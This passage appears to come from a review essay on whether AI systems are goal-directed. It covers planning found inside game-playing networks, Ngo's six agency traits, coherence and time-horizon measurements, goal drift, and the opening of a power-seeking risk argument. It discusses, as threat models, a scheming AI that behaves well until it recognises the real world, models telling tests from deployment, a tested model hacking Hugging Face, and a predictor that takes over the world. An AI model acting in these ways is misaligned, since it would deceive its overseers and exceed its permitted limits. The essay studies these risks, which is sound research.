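Even where the theorem applies, it shows less than a mechanistic criterion requires. Richens and colleagues make clear that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A lookup table with an entry for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, because an experimenter could extract the probabilities from its choices. The conclusion depends on the definition of "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have applied the term to things as different as video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it for any sufficiently accurate approximation of the environment's probabilities,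 wherever it comes from. The result is still useful, because if a system can carry out varied tasks with many steps, no one can argue that it is safe on the grounds that it has no knowledge of how its actions affect the world.

### Plans inside game-playing networks

To find out whether a network uses such knowledge to plan, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, using a version with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They trained the network on 250 million moves by model-free reinforcement learning, which does not supply a world model or a planning routine.

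One group of researchers counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is close to a planning-based criterion because the agent doesn't need a separate world model or an explicit objective, although the researchers tested it by looking at the agent's mechanism.

The researchers first guessed how the network might represent a plan. For each square, it might encode the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. To check, they trained linear probes, simple formulas used to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. A probe for one square had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to work out a solution to the puzzle itself. The probes predicted the network's future moves and pushes much better than similar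 probes given only the board.

When the researchers drew the probes' output as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built several routes at a time, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, it extended a short route, then dropped it for a longer one when the short one turned out to be blocked. Forcing the player to stand still for five steps gave the network more time to compute, and the plans became more accurate. During training, these internal plans appeared at about the same stage as the network's ability to solve more puzzles when it had extra time.

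The researchers then changed the network's plans. They designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 with the same choice for a box. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. They altered its activations so that it represented the squares on the short route as never used and the first square of the long route as the next step. They counted an intervention as successful if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of a similar size in random directions.

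| Layer of the network | Player rerouted, planned change | Player rerouted, random change | Box rerouted, planned change | Box rerouted, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between directions, so the result for boxes in layer 1 is not strong evidence that the network acts on the plan. The result for boxes in layer 3 is much harder to explain unless it does. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which a plan improved. The interventions changed planned moves rather than an objective, so they do not show that the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

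*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how a Sokoban network can do this. The researchers partly reverse-engineered a network that stores future moves in particular groups of activations. The connections between these groups encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. This is a form of backtracking, a standard search technique. Ngo predicted in 2020 that an advanced AI trained without a world model would end up planning with an implicit one anyway, and these networks show that this can happen on a small scale.

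There is similar but less complete evidence from chess. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network in the chess program Leela. They chose puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves, and altered the network's activations for one square at a time. Altering the activations for squares where later moves in the solution would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its next move. They tested only one line of play for each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it looks ahead varies considerably between positions. This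 partly supports Hubinger and colleagues' guess that a good chess network would have to learn something like a tree search, but nobody has described the network's algorithm precisely.

A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the same kind of network finds the solution but loses it before the final output. The look-ahead still operates, but preferences learned in training override it, so anyone who predicted the move from the look-ahead would be wrong. Like a finding about behavior, a finding about mechanism may therefore not hold outside the situations that researchers have examined.

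Plans are also unusually easy to look for in Sokoban and chess. The rules are known, and researchers can tell from the board what a plan would consist of, so Bush and colleagues could write down two likely concepts and train probes for them. They leave open whether networks in general learn to plan in environments in general. Nobody has a comparable description of what a plan would consist of for a language model that answers email and writes software.

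## Scoring a system on Ngo's six traits

A program that answers email and writes software may partly meet several of these criteria without clearly meeting any. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo listed six traits that a system can have to different degrees, instead of looking for a single property. He compared being goal-directed to being intelligent, which takes a range of abilities. The traits describe how a system thinks, because a system can be trying to achieve a goal without taking the best actions for it.

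In Ngo's *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a collection of reviewers' comments on a draft, alignment researcher Adam Gleave said he would have preferred to test whether a trained system still pursues the intended goal in an unfamiliar environment. Ngo replied that both failure and success in such a test can have several causes. Telling these causes apart requires guessing how the system thinks, so he thought the definition might as well refer to that thinking.

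| Trait | What the system does | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world | A physics model with a detailed picture of the world that leaves out the model and its outputs |
| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that only considers solving one subproblem after another |
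| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps a promise whatever the result |
| Scale | Takes account of effects far away in space and time | An agent that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a unit toward the one plan it judges best | A group whose members pull in different directions |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plan as circumstances change | An AI that can carry out a group's plan but can't rethink it well |

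Ngo presented the list as a good starting point, but not as precise or complete. Self-awareness is the most unusual item. Shimi, Campolo and Collman found no other source that required it for goal-directedness, and left it out of their five tests. But it matters for the argument about power, because a system that isn't part of its own model of the world can't work out that being switched off would interfere with its goal.

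Shimi also doubted that restricting a system's plans makes it less goal-directed, and thought the restriction might only make deception harder. Ngo answered that no single missing trait determines whether a system is goal-directed, but each one makes it less so. People often consider only things they have seen others do, and he thought this definitely makes them less goal-directed.

### Goals made of concepts

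The six traits don't specify what a goal is. Ngo proposed that an agent's goals are built from whatever concepts it has. Those concepts may refer to outcomes, rules or the agent's own thinking, so a goal can be a rule such as "never lie" as well as an outcome such as "cure malaria".

On this view, a goal carries over to new situations the way its concepts do. An agent trained in a simulation might transfer its attitude toward a simulated object to the object's real-world counterpart. To predict what the agent will do, one would have to know which concepts it has, how they generalize and how it reasons about them. Ngo admitted that this looked intractable.

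Shimi asked whether such goals were just utility functions restricted to give the same number to outcomes that the agent's concepts don't distinguish. Ngo liked grouping outcomes this way but was not confident that it would suit every concept, and he thought rules would be hard to fit in. Shimi then suggested temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It can express "reach one of these states" and "never enter this state" equally well, and the second looks a lot like a rule.

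Ngo's proposal defines goals broadly. "Pick actions that start with the letter A" would qualify for any agent that has the concept of a letter, although Shah was sure that it should not. This broad definition also fits awkwardly with the trait of consequentialism, because an agent devoted to a rule has a definite goal but still gets a low score. That low score is acceptable if the scores are meant to measure danger, because a rule such as "never lie" gives an agent little reason to seek power.

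### Scoring five systems

Ngo applied the traits to real systems only in passing. He thought a calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes drivers according to traffic, and it may have some of the other traits slightly. A question-answering system could work without planning or without consequentialism.

The table below scores each trait on an illustrative scale, where 0 means absent, 1 slight, 2 moderate and 3 strong. An asterisk marks a score based on judgment alone, because the observation beside it would fit quite different scores. The question-answering system only produces text, while the coding agent edits files and runs programs at a user's request.

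| Trait | Calculator | GPS navigator | Question-answering system | Human | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0: stores only numbers and operations | 1*: shows the car on its map, but not the effect of its advice on traffic | 1*: describes itself as an AI, perhaps by rote | 3: predicts how others will react to their actions | 2*: keeps track of its own edits and what they did |
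| Planning | 0: runs one fixed procedure for each key | 2: compares many routes, but nothing except routes | 1: splits a question into subproblems in a set order | 2: makes long plans, but often considers only what others have done | 2: lists many steps in advance, but often only one such list |
| Consequentialism | 0: gives the same sum whatever anyone does with it | 1: ranks routes by arrival time alone | 0*: shows no sign of choosing answers for their effect on readers | 2: saves for later needs, but also keeps costly promises | 2*: keeps changes that pass the tests, perhaps from habit |
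| Scale | 0: responds only to the keys pressed | 1: looks ahead to the end of the trip | 0*: shows no interest in anything after the answer | 3: sometimes works for results centuries away | 1*: works for hours on a task, with no clear interest in anything later |
| Coherence | 0*: is perfectly consistent, but has no plan | 2*: gives directions for one route at a time | 1*: may contradict itself from one answer to the next | 2: holds an aim for years, but breaks resolutions | 2*: mostly keeps to the task, but may undo its own work |
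| Flexibility | 0: can't correct a mistyped number | 1: finds a new route after a missed turn, but can change nothing else | 0*: answers follow-up questions, but has no plan to revise | 3: finds another way to work when the trains stop | 2: reads an error message and tries something else |

Nine of the twelve scores for the question-answering system and the coding agent rest on judgment alone, but none of the human's scores do. People have long watched one another in all sorts of situations, and they know from their own experience what conflicting aims are like. With the coding agent, the same behavior could come from weighing outcomes or from a habit that training has rewarded.

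Ngo gave no weights or thresholds for the traits and no exact rule for combining them. He came closest in a reply to Shimi, where he wrote that a system should count as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of them. If a score of 2 counts as high, the human qualifies with six high scores out of six and the coding agent with five. If only a 3 counts as high, nothing in the table qualifies, because even the human scores 3 on only three traits. If every trait has to score at least 2, the coding agent fails on scale, where its score is a guess.

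The choice of rule would matter less if the traits rose and fell together, since any reasonable rule would then rank systems in much the same order. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview, Filan described the traits as sliders and contrasted this picture with Yudkowsky's view that there is just one natural way to shape the world coherently toward simple goals. Ngo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about extremely intelligent systems. He was not convinced that the traits are so tightly linked in systems somewhat better than humans, which might surpass people at mathematics or alignment research before they surpass them at gathering resources and fighting. If he is right, a single total score is least informative for these systems, which people will have to assess first.

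### An optimizer in disguise

Shimi's main objection was that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together describe an "optimizer in disguise." A system that considers plans and picks the one with the best outcome needs a way to rank outcomes. Ngo had criticized Hubinger and colleagues for requiring an explicitly represented objective, but the consequentialism trait on his own list seems to need one too.

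Ngo replied that his definition relies more on the system representing the values of its choices than on it representing an objective function, and admitted that he didn't know how much of an improvement this was. This did not satisfy Shimi, who agreed that explicit representation is a strange requirement but thought Hubinger and colleagues at least stated it openly, while Ngo's list left the same idea implicit.

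The two requirements differ because a navigator might store the judgment that the coast road is better than the highway without containing any formula that implies it. The CoinRun agent's critic contained values of this kind, which are easier to find than an objective spread across millions of weights. But the agent did not stop at the wall to which its critic assigned a high value, so finding a system's values does not show that it acts on them.

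### Whether training has to select for the traits

Ngo thought a system could become very intelligent without acquiring these traits. He argued that agency is a set of abilities that develop only if training selects for them. The human visual system does very useful work but is not very goal-directed in its own right. Similarly, he could imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer and still have none of the six traits.

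In the *Commentary*, Ngo compared three ways of training an advanced AI. Competition between many agents in a simulated world would almost certainly favor more agentic thinking. Training purely on information, starting with language and then mathematics, might favor it very weakly. Training a single agent in a simulated world, with rewards for building interesting things, might or might not favor it. He suspected that making a system agentic is nearly as hard as making it intelligent, so training that only slightly favors agency would not be enough.

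Part of his evidence was Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard are often the easiest for machines. It suggested to him that building an AI that does scientific research might be easier than building one with goals and desires. Several reviewers were unimpressed:

- Buck Shlegeris thought the paradox depends on which tasks one picks, since writing fast code and proving theorems were then hard for people and computers alike.
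- Shah thought it was mostly about older systems that people programmed by hand with logical rules. It is far easier to train a neural network to make a simulated cheetah run than to play Go well.
- Gleave defended the paradox in a weaker form. Making the cheetah run is unusually simple, and a fairer comparison with Go would be controlling a robot dog that hunts an animal.

The history of language models is better evidence for Ngo's view than the paradox is. He told Shlegeris in 2020 that he would still be surprised if a language model could write good code and do good mathematics before there was agentic general AI, though less surprised than he would once have been. Language models now do both. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that these models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act as them. This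 is close to Ngo's claim but not very reassuring, because developers do train them that way.

Ngo himself gave the counterargument. Human intelligence developed because our ancestors had to achieve their goals in an open-ended world. An AI trained in a similarly rich environment will usually do better if it thinks about the distant effects of its actions, especially if it has competitors to outwit. Companies will also favor the methods that produce the most agentic systems, because the broader an AI's job, the more useful it is for the AI to find its own ways of doing it. For example, a question-answering system with the goal of helping people understand the world might be much more useful than one that only gives accurate answers.

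Kokotajlo thought that goals might emerge even from training an AI purely to predict. He imagined evolving a good predictor that can also act, by natural selection. At first it would walk into a pitch-black hole, where its predictions would always be right. With enough selection, it would learn to gather resources, take over the world, and make the world simple, secure and easy to predict.

Ngo answered that one has to show that training gives the AI motives and skills that would later lead it to take over, since it can't do so during training. Showing that taking over would improve its predictions is not enough. If the AI had read-only access to the internet and no enemies, it might never learn to use its ability to act for anything except scrolling. It might also come to want to understand the world rather than to predict it, and that goal would give it no reason to control anything.

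Kokotajlo doubted that understanding and predicting differ so clearly. He accepted that the details of training matter, but expected goals to become more likely as developers move a system from a fixed body of text to reading the web, then to writing on it, and then to controlling robots. Ngo's reply is logically sound, since a behavior can be useful without training having instilled it. But coding agents are already well along Kokotajlo's progression, so the case of a system that only reads is less and less relevant to what companies build.

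### Tests of self-awareness

A test of self-awareness in Ngo's sense must check whether a system includes itself in its picture of the world and whether it takes its own effects into account when it chooses. Existing tests mostly address the first, by checking what a model knows about itself. The Situational Awareness Dataset, released by Rudolf Laine and colleagues in 2024, has more than 13,000 questions, some of which test whether a model can recognize its own writing, predict its own behavior, or tell a test from real use. All 16 models tested, now several generations old, did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Models trained as chat assistants beat the versions without that training, although they had no such advantage in general knowledge. This fits Ngo's view that self-awareness depends on what training selects for and doesn't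 simply come with knowing more.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took pairs of outcomes that a language model had ranked, described a future in which the model's preference between them had flipped, and measured how much the model liked that future. Larger models were more opposed to futures that reversed their strongest preferences. This suggests that the models can connect a description of a changed AI with their own present values. It doesn't show that they would act on that connection, and the researchers did not claim that the models resist having their values changed.

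Answers of this kind can also be unstable. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time, so a single answer would be a poor guide to how the model represents its own situation.

Developers have a practical reason to want better tests. Ngo worried that they can't train an AI not to turn on people, because they can't simulate the situations in which it would have the chance. Matthew Graves, another reviewer, replied that developers could build increasingly convincing simulated opportunities and train the AI not to take them. He thought this would fail only if the AI had a reliable way to recognize the real world. He gave the example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the factors of a very large number that the developers can't factor. It would pass every simulation because the developers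 couldn't show it those factors.

### Two measures of coherence

Coherence in Ngo's sense is internal unity. Someone who repeatedly makes and abandons the same resolution lacks some of this unity, because what they do one month works against what they did the month before. Ngo told Shimi that an agent does not have to keep one goal forever, but it has to keep it for more than a few minutes, with the whole system working toward it.

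Two research teams have since measured what they called coherence in language models. Mazeika and colleagues found that it increases as models become more capable, while Hägele and colleagues found that more capable models are often less coherent. The teams measured different things, so their results don't conflict.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences fit a single ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred, in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the following formula matched the models' choices as closely as possible:

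P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and another outcome has an average utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

The formula predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Circular preferences were also rarer in larger models, and appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes in the largest. A model that answered at random would produce a circle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. Shah's construction does not undermine this test, because the experimenters fix the list of outcomes in advance, so a model can fail. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven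 newer models and outcomes in four subject areas. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

It is less clear that models act on these rankings. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examined models' choices rather than their stated preferences, and also found that coherence rises with capability. But it cites one study that found only moderate coherence in such choices, and another in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to improve their work and found no reliable effect. A model could rank outcomes very consistently without having a plan to bring any of them about.

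Hägele and colleagues wanted to know how models fail. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Their measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

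For coding tasks, they recorded which of a set of automatic checks each attempt passed. Suppose there are ten checks, and one agent always passes the same eight. It fails predictably, so its average error of 0.2 is all bias and its incoherence is 0. Another agent passes each check 80% of the time, at random. Its average error is also 0.2, but the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, so its incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8.

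On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions also take longer, which could explain this, but among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more coherent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones coherence stayed level or fell with size, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent that acts in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

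Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This inference drew heavy criticism. On LessWrong, RobertM pointed out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion.

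Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that he would still prefer the model with high variance, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would change from one run to the next. He also argued that a scheming AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. This is true only if the AI has begun to act. An AI waiting for its chance would presumably answer the science questions correctly and fix the code, so neither bias nor variance would reveal it.

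A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. It might rank all 500 outcomes without a circle and still fail a different check each time it writes a program. Neither measure tests for internal unity, which is whether the parts and stages of a single run work toward one plan. In the discussion under *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The same author mentioned that they had not studied whether the errors within a single run are related to one another. Measuring that would come closer to Ngo's trait, because it could distinguish an agent whose mistakes all serve one unintended aim from an agent that makes unrelated mistakes.

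## Checking how far a system's aims reach

Gathering money, computers or influence takes time, so an agent whose aim ended with the current job would have little use for power, even if all its mistakes served that one unintended aim. Shimi, Campolo and Collman suggested in their review that this is probably why alignment writers, unlike psychologists and Dennett, made long-term consequences part of goal-directedness.

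Shah said his own concern was "long-term goal-directed behavior". He listed several alternatives, including act-based agents, which serve only the short-term preferences of their supervisor. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources and time. A service that designs engines might be far better at it than any person, but its job ends when it delivers the design, so it has no later plans that extra computers could help with.

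Ngo includes the trait of scale for the same reason. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he points out that resources and new technology are useful for carrying out further large-scale plans. Instrumental convergence therefore leads to a dangerous pursuit of power only in agents whose final goals are large enough to benefit from these resources and technology.

### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

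People call an AI system "long-horizon" when it can finish long tasks, when distant effects influence its choices, or when it pursues an aim beyond the setting where it was given that aim. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

| Property | A system that might have only this property | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | A coding agent that does a week's work but cares only whether the code passes its tests | Give it longer and longer tasks |
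| Scale | A simple program that chooses a savings plan by the income it will pay in forty years | Offer it choices between near and distant effects |
| Pursuit beyond the setting | An assistant that has ten minutes to get a coffee and hacks the café's ordering system to jump the queue | Block the ordinary means and leave unusual ones open |

### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known figures on task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes their average time as the length of each task. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon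 of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newer model. METR has since added much longer tasks and published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that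 take a person about a working week. The length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

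METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation from METR's data with figures on work inside OpenAI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes.

Whichever figure is right, it measures only task length. METR warns that a time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent acts on its own, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A long horizon does suggest that an agent can look ahead within a task, because METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent pieces. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour math problems as one-hour tasks. But an agent may plan carefully for the last step of a week's work and be indifferent to everything after it. So one of Drexler's services could have a time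 horizon of a year and still be safe in the way he intended.

### How much a distant effect counts

A common way to represent scale in time is a discount factor d between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for dᵗ times its full value. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 100 after 50 steps. If d is 0.9, the later reward is worth 100 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.52, so the agent takes the 1. If d is 0.99, the later reward is worth about 60.5, so the agent waits. Both agents may predict the future equally well and differ in only one number, like the far-sighted and near-sighted systems that Xu compared.

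The discount factor d can also determine whether gathering resources is worthwhile. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 per step forever, starting now, or earn nothing for 20 steps while it acquires machines and then earn 3 per step forever. The first option is worth 1/(1 − d), and the second is worth 3d²⁰/(1 − d).

| Discount factor | Earn at once | Acquire machines first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.6 |
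| 0.99 | 100 | 245 |

The impatient agent leaves the machines alone only because they take so long to acquire. If it could acquire them in ten steps or fewer, it would do so too. A steep discount is therefore less reassuring in a system that could gain power quickly.

Shimi was unsure what it meant for a choice to be "sensitive" to long-term effects, as Ngo's trait requires. Ngo answered that differences in expected long-term outcomes must sometimes change what the agent does now. Even the impatient agent meets that standard, because it would wait 50 steps for a reward of 200, which is worth 1.03 to it. Shimi replied that this is a matter of degree, since letting a distant outcome decide one choice is very different from focusing on distant outcomes in general. A score for scale would have to reflect how much distant effects count.

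Researchers have tried to estimate how far a language model's aims reach, mostly by asking about money. In *EconEvals* (2025), a model chooses on a user's behalf between $100 now and a different sum one month to five years later. The researchers then find the annual interest rate that best fits its choices. For example, a model that will wait a year only for more than $110 has an implied rate of about 9.5%, compounded continuously.

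Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists give to people. In the usual model of human answers, a sum A due in D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. The discount rate k was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the language models. At a k of 0.013, $100 due in 100 days is worth $43 today, and at 0.004 it is worth $71.

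On this evidence the models look several times more patient than people, but their choices are not very consistent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, in some cases with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small model at the center of the study, chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only frontier ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed for longer deadlines. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that most models' choices between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones did not fit normal discounting. A single discount factor would describe such a model poorly.

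Even consistent answers might not reveal a model's own aims. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller amounts sooner. When asked to explain its answer, it wrote that it had no preferences or use for money and had estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. The model may not have actually chosen that way, but *EconEvals* has a similar difficulty, because a model's choice for a user may reflect its prediction of what the user wants. All these results, like the rankings in "Utility Engineering", are about hypothetical outcomes.

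Some evidence suggests that a model contains something like an adjustable setting for patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern of numbers to one layer of Qwen3-4B's activations, which multiplied the odds of its preferring a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4. Reversing the pattern pushed the model toward short-term answers. The researchers call the evidence suggestive and leave agents that act over many steps to future work. A more direct test of scale would be to observe whether an agent at work gives up some success on its task for an effect that comes after the task ends. Questions about money can't replace that test.

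### The cup and the coffee

Ngo came to think that "large-scale" might be a bad name for the goals that worried him, because the danger also depends on how an agent thinks about its goal. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table has in mind a particular cup, a particular table and particular kinds of action. If the cup could somehow get there only after world peace, they would give up on the cup rather than start working for world peace. Ngo thought this was because concepts apply within a context and people can tell when they have left it, not because people have good values.

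Ngo's other example is someone who wants a coffee and could raise their chance of getting one by 1% by ordering ten. They might decide against it to save money. But even if money didn't matter, they might never consider it, because they are thinking "get a coffee" and not "make it as likely as possible that I have coffee". Some people pursue certain goals as if those goals were tagged "ignore context", and Ngo was unsure which way of thinking an AI would learn by default.

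Suppose developers reward an AI for solving math problems, and all it can do in training is think about them. It might learn the goal of solving problems by any means, or the goal of solving them by thinking. Both would earn the same reward, but only the first goal gives the AI a reason to seize more computers. Ngo thought the more limited kind of goal seemed more natural for jobs such as managing a particular factory.

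One commenter found the distinction useful but would have called it a difference in agency, not in goals. A system that tries to prove a theorem by thinking may have the same goal as one that first takes power and converts the galaxy into a supercomputer. But the second system considers larger and more varied plans and must understand its own place in the world, so it scores higher on several of Ngo's traits.

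This objection works well for the coffee, since the person never considers ordering ten, but less well for the cup, since that person understands what it would take and declines. A simpler explanation for the cup is that world peace takes enormous effort and having a cup on a table is worth very little, though the effort might not deter an AI as much.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter could offer an unusual means that costs almost nothing and breaks no rule, like ten free coffees. The experimenter would also have to check whether the system can think of that means when asked. If it can't, its ability to plan is limited. If it can, but doesn't use that means even when the ordinary ones fail, its goal probably doesn't extend beyond its context.

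Another commenter suspected that Ngo was assuming an AI with common sense, which would mean it was already aligned. Ngo replied that common sense is generally useful, and that an AI trained to follow instructions may need it to work out what people mean. Ngo's reply explains why an AI would understand the ordinary limits of a task, but is a weaker reason to think the AI would treat them as limits on its own goal.

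### Whether aims learned on small tasks grow

Training tasks are usually smaller and shorter than the work people eventually want done, so training does not directly select for very large aims. But Ngo thought it likely that aims learned on small tasks would generalize to larger ones. An agent rewarded for accumulating resources in training might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible. Agents trained to compete in a small arena might still want to outdo one another in a much larger one. He also expected developers to encourage large-scale aims, because an AI that runs a company has to choose actions based on their worldwide effects over years or decades.

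His main evidence is human history. Evolution never significantly favored people who cared about events centuries away or on the other side of the world, yet some people devote their lives to influencing such events. There is a small parallel in machine learning, where an agent that Koch and colleagues trained to open chests kept collecting keys it could not use. But in that experiment a means became an aim, which is different from an aim growing in scale.

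Ngo also gave reasons to doubt the human comparison. People evolved short-term drives, including a drive for power itself, so it is hard to know how much of their pursuit of influence comes from reasoning about distant goals. Humanity took over the world through many individuals each extending their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly farther, without anyone planning centuries ahead. The human case shows that large aims can develop from small beginnings, but a single case is little evidence of how often this would happen in a trained network.

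An aim that extends beyond one task would also have to last through a long one. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how far agents departed from an assigned goal over more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Every agent tended to drift more when it had to adapt over a long period and was under pressure to change course. The researchers traced some of the drift to agents increasingly copying patterns from earlier in the text.

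Newer agents keep to their assigned goals more reliably than older ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, and recent ones mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when they started with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and failed to return to the assigned goal.

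These experiments test whether an agent keeps a goal within its setting. An agent that pursues profit to the end of a simulation may stop pursuing it afterward. The inherited drift fits Ngo's idea that goals depend on context, but it also means that a bad context can supply a bad goal. A model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which is evidence that a system can act well outside its intended setting. One incident can't establish how common this is, or whether the model would have kept its aim after the test.

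Testing Ngo's claim directly would require training similar agents on tasks of different sizes and then putting them all in a much larger environment. The experimenters would check whether each agent stopped after finishing the kind of task it was trained on or used the extra time and resources to pursue the same aim further. None of these studies makes that comparison.

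## Putting the criteria into the power-seeking argument

An aim that extends beyond one task gives a system a use for power, but the system also has to recognize that use and act on it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built this requirement into a version of the risk argument that does without utility functions. It consists of six claims about the years up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

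1. People will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI systems that have advanced capabilities, plan agentically and are strategically aware.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
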